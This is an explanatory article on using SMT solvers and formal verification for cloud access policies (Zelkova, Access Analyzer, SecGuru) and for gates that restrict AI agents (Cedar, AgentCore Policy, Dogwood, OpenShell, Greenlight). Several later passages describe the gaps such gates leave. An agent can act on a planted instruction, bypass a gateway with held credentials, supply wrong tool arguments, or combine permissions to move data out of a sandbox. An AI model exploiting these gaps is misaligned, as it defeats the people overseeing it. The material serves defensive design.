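AWS's analysis tool, Zelkova, translates policies like these into formulas for an SMT solver. The formula for a policy has variables for the principal, the action and the resource, and it is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. If a statement lists several principals, actions or resources, the request has to match one of each. If it has several conditions, the request must meet all of them. Zelkova then combines the statements as follows:

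policy = (allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

The lecturer wants to know whether there is a request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. In SMT-LIB, the question looks like this:

```
(declare-const p String)    ; principal
(declare-const a String)    ; action
(declare-const r String)    ; resource

(define-fun old_allows () Bool
  (and (= a "getObject")
       (or (and (= p "students") (= r "cs240/Exam.pdf"))
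           (and (= p "tas")
                (or (= r "cs240/Exam.pdf")
                    (= r "cs240/Answer.pdf"))))))

(define-fun new_allows () Bool
  (and (= a "getObject")
       (str.prefixof "cs240/" r)
       (not (and (= p "students") (= r "cs240/Answer.pdf")))))

(assert (and new_allows (not old_allows)))
(check-sat)      ; sat
(get-model)      ; prints one such request
```

The solver returns "satisfiable" and can print a request that proves it, such as one where p is "visitor", a is "getObject" and r is "cs240/ClassRoster.pdf". The asterisk after "cs240/" covers every file in the folder, including the class roster, and the asterisk in the principal's place covers everyone. A visitor can also read the exam answers, because the "deny" statement applies only to students.

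A solver may return any request that satisfies the constraints, including an unhelpful one in which the visitor's name is an empty string. In 2018 Zelkova itself returned only a verdict, and Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request as future work.

To get the full verdict, Zelkova also has to look for a request that the old policy allows and the new one forbids. In this example there is none, so the new policy is strictly more permissive. The two queries together have four possible outcomes:

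| Does the new policy allow something the old one forbids? | Does the old policy allow something the new one forbids? | Verdict on the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

The same comparison works when there is no old policy, because administrators can write the properties they want as a policy, in the language they already use. Suppose the university decides that people may read course files only from its own network. An administrator can write a boundary policy with one statement that allows reading from the university's network and another that allows every other action from anywhere. Any request that the lecturer's policy allows but the boundary policy forbids must be an attempt to read a file from outside the network.

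### Text patterns, addresses and missing fields

Most of the difficulty in the translation comes from text. Zelkova turns the pattern "cs2\*/Exam\*" into two constraints: the text starts with "cs2" and contains "/Exam". For the pattern "ab\*bc", it requires that the text start with "ab" and end with "bc", but it must also exclude "abc", which meets both constraints without matching the pattern. When a pattern has more than two asterisks, or a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more powerful notation for text patterns that is harder for solvers to handle.

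Zelkova represents an internet address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of ones and zeros. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0, while 11.22.0.0/16 fixes only the first 16. The solver can therefore prove that a policy restricted to the first range is at least as strict as one restricted to the second. The policy language can compare numbers but can't add or multiply them, and it has no loops. These restrictions keep the questions decidable, though some could take impractically long in the worst case.

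A request may also lack a field that a condition mentions, so each optional field gets an extra true-or-false variable that records whether it is present. Backes and colleagues show why this matters with two policies for a message queue. The first accepts messages only from a source called "mytopic". The second names the same source but uses the operator "ForAllValues", which checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send a message to that queue by leaving the field out. Zelkova correctly reports that only the second queue is open to the world. A person comparing the two policies would have to know exactly what "ForAllValues" means to notice the difference.

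### Is this bucket public?

AWS customers want to know whether strangers can read their files. To answer that with a policy comparison, AWS needs a boundary policy that allows only trusted principals. AWS wanted a protection that anyone could turn on with one click, so it has to determine who is trusted without asking the customer.

*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) describes the solution. AWS trusts the individual accounts, networks and users that a policy names, and counts the policy as public if it allows any request from outside that set. The lecturer's old policy is not public because it allows only the two groups it names, but the new one is public because it allows a request from any principal.

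This definition needs an extra rule for internet addresses, since a company may list a range of thousands without meaning "everyone". After discussions with customers, AWS set the limit at 2²⁴ addresses, about 16.8 million, and counts any policy that admits more as public. Solvers are good at finding one solution but have no built-in way to count them, so the researchers found an encoding that checks the limit with a single solver call. The check takes under three seconds for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

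A tool called Block Public Access applies the definition in S3. *Block Public Access* (2020) calls the property that the tool checks "trust safety". The tool builds a formula that describes untrusted access, and if the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, this proves that the policy permits no such access. To make the check fast enough, the tool first reduces the policy to a much smaller one that covers only untrusted requests.

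The check runs while the customer waits. Rungta (2022) explains in *A billion SMT queries a day* that S3 calls Zelkova whenever somebody attaches or changes a bucket policy. If the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown", S3 classifies the bucket as public and locks it down, which sometimes shuts out legitimate users.

Other AWS services use the same engine. The S3 web console labels each bucket "Public" or "Not Public". AWS Config, an auditing service, repeats its checks when a policy changes. GuardDuty, which detects threats, needs certain permissions, so Zelkova checks that a policy grants them. Rungta considers the main innovation to be that AWS's services query Zelkova on the customer's behalf. Earlier tools relied on customers to formulate the right query.

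### From a verdict to a list of findings

AWS can check every customer's policies for public access, but most policies share resources with particular outsiders, such as a supplier or an auditor, and only the customer knows which of them should have access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method for determining who has access under a policy, instead of whether the policy is correct. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, uses this method to give the customer a short list of findings, each describing a group of requests that the policy allows.

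It can be hard to tell at a glance who has access under a policy, even one with only three statements. In one example, the first statement allows requests from two networks, vpc-a and vpc-b. The second allows requests from an organization called o-2. The third denies requests from vpc-b unless they come from organization o-1.

Listing every possible request is hopeless, given that there are 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in the newer internet format alone. But the policy mentions only two networks and two organizations, and it treats all others alike. That leaves nine kinds of request:

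| | Organization o-1 | Organization o-2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network vpc-a** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network vpc-b** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

Reporting each allowed cell would give five findings. That is manageable, but real policies have many more fields, and each one multiplies the number of cells. Five is also more than necessary. Anyone on vpc-a has access whatever their organization, so the top row needs only one finding.

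The algorithm looks for such shortcuts by starting with the broadest description and narrowing it only when it has to. It begins with "any network, any organization". For this to be a fair summary, the policy would have to allow some request that no narrower description covers, which here means a request from an unnamed network and an unnamed organization. Zelkova finds that the policy denies all of those, so the algorithm moves on to the four descriptions that fix one field:

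- "Network vpc-a" becomes a finding, because requests from there succeed even from an unnamed organization.
- "Organization o-2" becomes a finding, because its requests succeed even from an unnamed network.
- "Network vpc-b" is too broad, because an unnamed organization gets nothing there.
- "Organization o-1" is too broad, because it gets nothing from an unnamed network.

The algorithm narrows the last two further and skips any combination that an existing finding already covers. One combination is left, vpc-b together with o-1, and the policy allows it. The result is three findings after six queries:

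1. The request comes from vpc-a.
2. The request comes from organization o-2.
3. The request comes from vpc-b and organization o-1.

Backes and colleagues prove that the findings always cover every request the policy allows, so a customer who judges all the findings acceptable can accept the whole policy. The findings can also cover requests the policy denies. The second finding, for example, includes requests from o-2 that come through vpc-b. An exact description would need the words "except from vpc-b", but the designers preferred short positive statements. The resulting errors are safe because a finding may overstate who has access, but the list never omits anyone who has it.

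The team tested the algorithm on policies in actual use. From a random sample of 1,387, they kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings, which had a median length of 91 lines. For 64% of these, the algorithm's list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. The average time to compute each finding was under 430 milliseconds for all but one policy. The team did not test whether reading the lists helps people make better decisions, which is the purpose of the service.

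Customers can archive a finding if they meant to grant the access. If they didn't, the service links to the policy so they can correct it, then reruns the analysis to confirm that the access is gone. It also repeats the analysis whenever a relevant policy changes.

### Running solvers at scale

In 2018 AWS called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In 2022 Rungta put the number of solver queries at a billion a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one call to Zelkova starts several solvers and Access Analyzer needs several calls for one policy. Still, no other use of SMT solvers described in this field runs at a similar scale. In 2018 Backes and colleagues measured a million randomly chosen questions and found that Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds.

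Those times depend on a portfolio, which runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. The first portfolio had Z3, CVC4 (an academic solver), and an extension of Z3 that AWS built for text patterns. In a comparison on two million checks, Z3 finished first about 96% of the time and CVC4 nearly 4%. The AWS extension finished first only 525 times, but often on questions that the other two would never have finished. For example, neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine that every text matching "ab\*b\*b\*b" also matches "a\*b\*b\*b". Such cases are rare, but they come up regularly at millions of queries a day.

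Rungta describes the risk AWS found in upgrading a solver when it wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. Engineers ran both on about 15,000 of Zelkova's queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 could not, but it also timed out on some that CVC4 could answer. In production, each of those timeouts could have changed a bucket's result from "not public" to "public", and the intended users would then have lost access even though nobody had changed the policy.

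The cause was a simplification rule that cvc5's developers had disabled. They restored it, but many of the easier queries still took two seconds in cvc5 and one in CVC4, so AWS decided to keep CVC4 and add cvc5 alongside it. When a solver has to check live actions, a new version that is equally correct and better on average can still block requests that used to go through.

AWS has since extended its use of cvc5 beyond Access Analyzer to the service that checks a language model's answers against written policies, and has begun to use it in Kiro, a programming environment built around AI agents. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to cvc5 alone.

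### Replacing the engine that decides live requests

Zelkova reasons about policies, while a separate authorization engine decides whether to allow each request. The engine handles a billion requests a second across more than 200 AWS services, or roughly 86,000 for each solver query that AWS runs. A solver that takes a tenth of a second would be far too slow for this, and the engine doesn't need one because all the values in a live request are known.

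An engine like this can still contain mistakes, in which case a proof about the policy would not describe what happens to real requests. By 2019, after about ten years of use, AWS found it increasingly hard to be sure that changing the engine would not break something for existing customers, so it decided to build a replacement and prove it correct. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-year project.

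The team wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes most of the proof work to SMT solvers. They began with a specification, a short, simple program that defines the right answer for every request but runs too slowly for production. They proved 52 properties of it, including that a "deny" always overrides an "allow". Then they wrote a fast version and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification on every input. The fast version has 2,751 lines of Dafny, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. Finally, they built a translator that converted the fast version into readable Java, so that engineers who didn't know Dafny could review the result.

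The specification was the weak point, because the team had to work out what the old engine did from its code and documentation, and a proof against a wrong specification would have been useless. Early tests with generated policies and requests exposed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine. During 2023 the team ran the new engine in the background on real traffic and compared its decisions with the old engine's, starting with 0.1% of requests and ending with all of them.

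This exposed seven more mismatches. In one, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the proofs, assuming nobody could need them in a system where a policy change takes seconds to spread. The old engine kept milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers. All seven mismatches came from the specification, not from the proofs or the tools.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, equivalent to about twelve days of AWS's entire traffic. AWS switched over in early 2024, kept the old engine running in the background for a month, found no differences and turned it off. The new engine takes 65% less time per request on average. Chakarov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the proofs, which let them try aggressive optimizations without fear of changing an answer.

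The proofs were also hard to maintain. At one stage, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one existing proof, often one unrelated to the change, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more robust by writing them out in more detail, which increased the proof in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100.

The project considered the new engine correct if it agreed with the old one. This was the right goal for customers who depended on the old engine's behavior, but it means the new engine also reproduces any decision of the old one that its designers would now regret. Cedar, the newer policy language that AWS uses to control agents, had no old behavior to preserve, and its developers test a handwritten engine against a proven specification.

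### Microsoft's network rules

Microsoft's experience adds evidence from a different company and a different kind of policy. Its cloud, Azure, has thousands of routers and firewalls, each with a list of rules about which data packets may pass. An incorrect "deny" can cut off a service, and an incorrect "permit" can expose a management system to attackers. According to Microsoft's history of the project, engineers reviewed changes to these lists by hand, considering what would happen to various kinds of traffic, until a tool called SecGuru replaced those reviews.

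Packets suit a solver even better than access requests do. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, encode each one as five numbers of fixed length: the addresses and ports of the sender and the receiver, and the protocol. Z3 does the reasoning. SecGuru also has to handle two conventions about conflicting rules. In some of Azure's filters a "deny" overrides any "allow", as at AWS. In routers the first matching rule decides, so the order matters. To encode a router's list, SecGuru works through it from the top:

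- If the rule is a "permit", the packet passes if it matches this rule or if the rest of the list lets it through.
- If the rule is a "deny", the packet passes if it does not match this rule and the rest of the list lets it through.
- At the end of the list, the packet does not pass.

Once both kinds of list are formulas, the same queries work on either. SecGuru compares an old and a new list much as Zelkova compares access policies, but it reports every difference, grouped into ranges, whereas a plain solver gives only one example. In one case, the old list accepts connections only from one block of addresses. The new list adds a line that permits "established" traffic from anywhere so that replies can get back in. SecGuru's report shows that this line admits every valid TCP packet from any sender, except those that open a connection, so an engineer can decide whether that is acceptable.

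Engineers can also write contracts, which describe traffic that an access control list must allow or block. Azure generates many of these contracts from templates, regularly collects the rules from its devices, and raises an alert when a device breaks its contract. The cause is often a rule that someone changed while investigating a fault and never changed back.

A list of access rules at the border between Azure and the internet had grown to more than 3,000 rules over several years, and updates to it often caused outages. Engineers wrote contracts for all the traffic they understood, then removed or merged rules step by step, checking the contracts before each change. They reduced the list to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage. On lists of 200 to 1,000 rules from real devices, checking a contract took about 0.3 seconds and listing all differences took up to three seconds. In the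 worst case, comparing two unrelated artificial lists of 15,000 rules took up to an hour.

Jayaraman and colleagues report "several instances" in which SecGuru stopped an incorrect change, but they don't say how many there were or how many errors got past it. The AWS papers give detailed figures for speed and volume, but none for how many mistaken policies customers corrected or how many leaks the checks prevented. The engineers who built these systems also wrote the reports on them. The checks have been in use for many years, which is good evidence that they are practical and that the companies find them worthwhile, but it is harder to tell how much they reduce harm.

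### Why the setting suits logic

Several features of cloud access control make these checks possible, and an agent's tools may or may not share them.

Cloud access requests have a fixed format. Every AWS request specifies a principal, an action and a resource, and each service publishes a list of its actions, so the engine doesn't have to interpret what "getObject" means. An agent's refund tool that takes a customer number and an amount is similar, unlike a tool that runs whatever command the agent writes.

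The policy language also has a precise meaning. Customers write their rules in it directly, so Zelkova only has to translate one formal language into another, and engineers can specify that translation once and test it thoroughly. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe how their software company built its own translation of the AWS language into Z3 to prove that none of its employees' accounts could ever reach customers' data. An airline's cancellation rules, by contrast, usually exist only in English, so somebody has to turn them into logic first.

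The facts are also reliable, because AWS itself records which account sent a request and which network it came through. A requester can't gain access by claiming to be someone else. In the airline example, the cancellation gate had no such record of whether the airline had cancelled the flight.

Finally, customers can wait a few seconds for a solver to do the hard reasoning, because it happens when they edit a policy. The hard reasoning about an agent's rules can also be done when the rules are written, but only if they are fixed in advance and don't depend on the conversation.

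### Intended access and actual use

Even in this favorable setting, a proof covers only the policy as written. Zelkova can prove that the lecturer's new policy lets anyone in the world read the course files, but it cannot determine whether the university meant to publish them. Rungta says that the correctness of an answer depends on asking the right question, so AWS goes too far when it tells customers that with Zelkova they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies. For example, a bucket that 16 million addresses can read may correctly count as "not public" under AWS's definition, which would surprise many owners.

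*Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how Access Analyzer discovers properties of a policy and presents them to customers, who judge which ones they intended. This is much easier than writing a formal specification, but it still takes attention. If an administrator archives a finding without reading it, the service will treat the access as intended from then on.

A set of policies can also allow something that no single policy grants, so checking each policy separately isn't enough. Suppose an employee can't read the payroll files but can edit the policy that protects them. The employee can add a statement that grants access and then read the files, and AWS will permit both steps. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* notes that detecting such privilege escalation often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate to each other.

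An access policy also doesn't control what people do with the access they have. Under both course policies, a teaching assistant may read the exam answers. If the teaching assistant then sends them to a student, the authorization engine has still worked correctly, because it checks only whether the teaching assistant may open the file. An AI agent working with the teaching assistant's permissions could also send the answers to a student after reading a planted instruction.

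## Agent gateways and sandboxes that use automated reasoning

AWS and NVIDIA have built gates for AI agents in which a solver analyzes the rules and a simpler program decides whether to allow each live call, as in cloud access control. The products differ in when the solver runs and how much of an agent's behavior the proofs cover. Most of the proofs cover one call at a time, but the newest product, AWS Greenlight, also analyzes sequences of calls.

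### Cedar

AWS wrote the policy language Cedar for access control in ordinary applications and released it as open source in May 2023. Its rules either permit or forbid a request. As in AWS's older access policies, a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

Suppose that an online shop gives an agent a refund tool. This rule lets the agent make refunds of less than $500:

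```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal's tags hold details from a signed login token, and the tool's arguments appear under "context.input". If the agent signs in as "refund-agent" and requests a $450 refund, the call matches the rule. A call for $600 doesn't match, so Cedar denies it even without a rule against large refunds.

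Cedar's designers left out features that would make rules hard to analyze. Rules can't loop or change data, so evaluation always ends. Integers are limited to 64 bits, so there are finitely many cases even when a rule multiplies two unknown numbers. With unbounded integers, no solver can decide every problem that involves such multiplication. Rules can match text against simple wildcard patterns but not regular expressions. With these limits, a solver can in principle always decide questions about a set of Cedar rules, though some may take a long time.

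If a rule causes an error, for example by reading a field that the request lacks, Cedar skips that rule. Skipping a "permit" rule is safe because it can only lead to a denial, but skipping a "forbid" rule may let a bad call through. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks rules before deployment against a schema, which describes the fields each request can contain. The validator rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field exists, which is why the rule above calls "hasTag" before "getTag".

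The engine that evaluates the rules could also have bugs. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) describes how the developers guard against this. They write a short, executable model of the engine and prove properties of it, such as that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". These proofs are now in Lean. They write the production engine in Rust, which is suited to fast code. They then use differential testing, in which a program generates random policies and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference.

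In 2024, Cedar's developers reported finding four bugs while working on the proofs, all in the validator, and 21 others through differential testing and other randomized tests. Without the tests, most of these bugs would have remained in the code that customers run.

Cedar's proofs apply to its Lean model, and only tests connect that model to the Rust code, although The Stack, a technology news site, describes Cedar as having "a small, formally verified engine". For its main authorization engine, AWS verified the production code itself, but most changes to the code broke the proofs. Cedar's developers can rewrite the Rust engine without changing the proofs, but they accept the risk that the engine and the model disagree on an untested input.

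### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its remote tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. AgentCore's Policy feature, which AWS made generally available in March 2026, checks each call at the gateway against Cedar rules.

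In an AWS example, an agent calls the refund tool to pay $450 on order 12345. The gateway turns this call into a Cedar request. It takes the principal from the login token and the action from the tool's name, sets itself as the resource, and copies the order number and amount into the context. Cedar then evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Every value is already known, so no solver runs during the call.

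The gateway also filters the list of tools an agent can see before it makes any call, leaving out those that the rules would deny whatever the arguments. It identifies them by partial evaluation, which means simplifying the rules with the values it already has. An agent could still try to call a hidden tool by guessing a common name or reading one in a document. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore slightly overstates the effect when it says the agent can't attempt to call tools missing from its list. The gateway would deny such a call anyway, so the main benefit is that the agent wastes fewer steps.

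The solver runs earlier, when someone writes rules or attaches them to a gateway. Administrators can write Cedar rules themselves or describe what they want in English and have a language model draft them. The validator first checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments. A solver-based tool called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical faults, and the language model uses the results to correct its draft. When an administrator attaches a finished set of rules, Cedar Analysis checks them together. If it finds a fault, the operation fails with a description of the problem.

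AWS gives examples of what the analysis can detect, which correspond to four kinds of solver query:

| Query | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can this "permit" ever apply? | The customer's tier is "Gold" and is also "Platinum" | Unsatisfiable, so the rule permits nothing |
| Is there a request this "permit" doesn't cover? | The order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 | Unsatisfiable, so the rule permits every bulk discount |
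| Does this "permit" allow anything that no "forbid" blocks? | Permit gold customers' refunds under $100; forbid gold and platinum customers' refunds under $500 | Unsatisfiable, so the "permit" has no effect |
| Does the new version allow anything the old one denied? | A ban on discounts for limited editions now applies only above 200 items | Satisfiable, for example with 73 items |

The last example is easy to misread because adding a condition usually makes a rule stricter, but here the condition narrows an exception and so allows more discounts. Google's tool for its own rule language can catch a similar mistake. In Google's example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent tidying the rule drops the production condition for port 443. The two versions look alike, but only the new one allows requests for port 443 outside production.

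A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If an administrator types $5,000 instead of $500, the rule still permits some refunds, denies others, and conflicts with no other rule. A comparison with the previous version would show that the new one is more permissive, but a person would have to notice that this was unintended. A rule can also fail a check when it is exactly what the company intended. During a suspected fraud, a company might forbid all refunds for a day. Every refund "permit" would then have no effect, just as in the accidental conflict in the table, and logic alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

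The decision on each call also depends on where its values come from. A customer's tier comes from the signed token, so the agent can't alter it, but the agent itself supplies the tool's arguments. This does no harm for a refund amount, because the tool pays the same amount that the gate checked. Other arguments are facts that the agent can get wrong. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool call. If the agent sends the wrong date, and the refund tool doesn't compare it with the order record, the gate can permit a refund on an order that is past the limit. The developer could avoid this by having the tool look up the date itself.

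### Dogwood and rules over sequences

A Cedar engine gives the same answer to the same request regardless of earlier events. This makes its decisions easy to audit and analyze, but InfoQ (2026) explains that it also limits Cedar to restricting single actions. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists uses including rate limits, required earlier steps and cumulative totals.

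A rule for refunds might combine two of these. In pseudocode, which is simpler than Dogwood's own syntax, it could look like this:

```
permit refund(customer, amount)
when  amount <= 100
and   earlier in this session,
      identity_check(customer) returned "verified"
and   (sum of earlier refunds in this session) + amount <= 500
```

Suppose that the agent starts by requesting a refund and then tries to make six more:

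| Call | Refunded before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $90 | $0 | Blocked, because nobody has checked the customer's identity |
| Identity check, which returns "verified" | $0 | Allowed by a separate rule |
| Five refunds of $90 to that customer | $0, rising to $360 | Allowed |
| Another refund of $90 | $450 | Blocked, because the total would reach $540 |

The gate makes all of these decisions without a solver. Writing the rule correctly is harder. If the rule required only that an identity check had taken place, a failed check or a check on a different customer would satisfy it. The rule's author must also decide whether a refund that the payment system rejected counts toward the total.

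The rule limits refunds only "in this session." AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each rule is checked only against the history of its own policy session. If the shop starts a new session for each conversation, a customer could receive $1,350 in $90 refunds over three conversations without breaking the rule. To enforce a limit per customer, the shop would need a session that covers all of that customer's conversations, or a record of past refunds that the gate can read.

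Administrators can first run a Dogwood rule in a log-only mode, in which the gateway records the rule's decisions without enforcing them. AWS tested its new authorization engine in much the same way, but the method works less well for agents. If a rule would have blocked the third call of a session, the later calls in the log come from an agent that wasn't blocked, and a blocked agent might have made different calls.

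### OpenShell and requests for new permissions

An agent with a command line may be able to bypass a gateway, particularly if it holds the password to the payment system. NVIDIA's OpenShell deals with this by running each agent in a sandbox, which restricts what the programs inside it can reach. All network access passes through OpenShell's supervisor, which the agent can't control. NVIDIA says the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. The agent never holds the real credentials. The supervisor inserts them only after a request has passed the checks, so an agent that found another way out still couldn't log in.

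Agents that work for hours often need permissions that nobody foresaw. For example, a coding agent may need to install a software package or contact a new service. NVIDIA lets a blocked agent propose a change to its own policy, which a person must then approve. When many agents send requests, that person may start approving them without reading them closely. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, treats this as the same problem AWS had already faced with cloud permissions. His team at NVIDIA used Z3 to build a prover that checks whether a proposed change stays within limits that people approved in advance.

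As in AWS's policy comparisons, the solver looks for a request that the proposed policy allows and the boundary forbids. Suppose the boundary lets an agent read all of a company's code but write only to a project called "website". If the agent asks for permission to write to every project whose name starts with "web", the solver finds a request that breaks the boundary, such as a write to "webshop-payments". If the agent asks instead to write to one folder inside "website", the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning no such request exists, and the change stays within what people have already accepted. The solver runs while the agent is working, but it checks proposed permissions instead of individual calls.

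If the boundary is a set of acceptable requests, checking each new permission separately is enough, because permissions that each lie inside the boundary also lie inside it when combined. Separate checks are not enough for rules about what permissions make possible together. A company may not mind an agent reading private code, or posting on a public forum, but an agent that can do both can publish the code. In its early work on the prover, NVIDIA searched for such combinations, including paths by which data could leave the sandbox.

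The prover can reason only about the parts of a policy that its engineers have translated into logic. An early version of the boundary check didn't cover deny rules, ranges of network addresses or controls on MCP tools. It returned "unsupported" for policies that used them rather than treating them as safe. This is the right default, but it meant the check couldn't settle many realistic requests, including those about tool calls.

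In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that OpenShell would adopt Cedar. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons: policy comparison is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal rules. The first reason addresses a weakness in OpenShell's original design, which used YAML for network policies. YAML is a general configuration format that does not define what a permission means, so NVIDIA had to define that meaning twice, in the supervisor and in the formulas for Z3. A proof would be misleading if the two definitions differed. Cedar already has a precise definition and a translation into logic. For temporal rules, Dogwood already accepts all existing Cedar policies.

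OpenShell is at an early stage. In the same month, it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software, as a Sandbox project. The foundation uses that label for experimental projects not yet widely tested in production (CNCF, 2026). Red Hat includes OpenShell in its AI platform only as a developer preview.

### AWS Greenlight

Policy in AgentCore checks the rules that administrators give it. AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, also helps companies work out what the rules should be. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from them. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.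 Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

Greenlight sends approved policies to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents. Either one enforces them outside the agent's software. By default, the agent can't use any tool or reach any network destination. After deployment, Greenlight can propose new rules based on records of the agent's actions, and people review the proposals.

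If the shop's agents have routinely made refunds without the required approval, rules drawn from their old logs may permit this. A reviewer who knows the written procedure may notice the error, but the solver won't detect it, because a rule that permits refunds without approval is logically consistent.

Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that AgentCore already enforces rules outside the agent. In his view, Greenlight adds rules that depend on what has already happened, a search through every order in which an agent could call its tools, and a check for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

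Listing the possible orders would be hopeless. With ten tools, there are a million sequences of six calls, and agents can make thousands of calls. A standard way to cover sequences of any length is proof by induction. To show that refunds in a session never exceed $500, an engineer asks the solver whether these four statements can all be true:

```
refunded <= 500                 (the limit holds before the call)
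refunded + amount <= 500        (the rule permits the call)
refunded' = refunded + amount   (the tool pays exactly this amount)
refunded' > 500                 (the limit fails after the call)
```

The statements can't all be true, because the second and third together contradict the fourth. A permitted refund therefore never breaks the limit. Each session starts with nothing refunded, so if no other tool pays refunds, the limit holds after any number of calls in any order.

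However, the third statement is an assumption about the refund tool. If the tool adds a $5 goodwill credit to each payment, five refunds of $100 will cost the shop $525, although the proof contains no error.

### What a Greenlight proof assumes

AWS publishes a page of limitations for Greenlight, which Dickson praises for setting out the assumptions behind each kind of result. CBINEWS reports these from his account:

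- The analysis assumes that tools did what they reported. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call contains that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- Results depend on how the analysis handles rounding.
- Some checks end without a conclusion.
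- The permission check covers only the runtime and gateway that the user names. It doesn't confirm that the agent has no access to some other gateway.

The harm from the spelling problem depends on the kind of rule. If a bank permits transfers only to a list of countries that includes "Germany", and a tool sends the code "DE", the gate blocks a legitimate transfer and somebody will probably complain. If the bank permits all transfers except those to "North Korea", and the tool sends "KP", the gate lets a forbidden transfer through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Deny by default doesn't help in the second case, because the broad "permit" rule already allows the transfer. Having the tool accept only standard country codes would prevent both errors.

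The last limitation comes from the old requirement that a reference monitor must check every access. A proof about one gateway does not cover a second gateway that another team has set up with its own rules and its own route to, for example, the payment system. An administrator has to find such routes or put the agent in a sandbox that blocks them.

Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the same report, asks what happens when an agent tries something for which nobody has written a rule. Deny by default blocks tools that nobody has approved, but it doesn't settle what happens when an agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way. If a rule permits the email tool without conditions, any message to any address will pass. The outcome therefore depends on how narrowly the company writes its "permit" rules, and narrow rules take more work and block more legitimate calls.

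### Claims of certainty and evidence of use

AWS says that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended", and Mzekandaba's report on the launch describes Greenlight as providing such certainty. Some of the results do justify the phrase "mathematical certainty". For example, if Cedar Analysis proves that a set of rules permits no refund over $500, a correct engine will block any such refund, whatever the arguments. But the proof covers only the rules as written, not whether they match what the organization intended. Dickson similarly says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right rulebook.

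The vendors' publications mostly describe designs. They are good evidence of where a gate sits, what it evaluates and when a solver runs, since the vendors built the systems and customers can inspect much of the code. But they offer only weak evidence of how much harm the gates prevent. AWS, for example, writes that its loop of drafting and checking "significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies", but gives no figure for the accuracy before or after. To measure a gate's effect, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it, then count forbidden actions, wrongful blocks and finished tasks.

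The companies that Pogorelec names as early users of Greenlight describe what they plan to do with it. Delta Air Lines intends to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. It also wants a record of why each decision was made, which a gate can supply even if it never blocks anything. Adopting the tools will take work beyond the software itself. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put the new tools in place.

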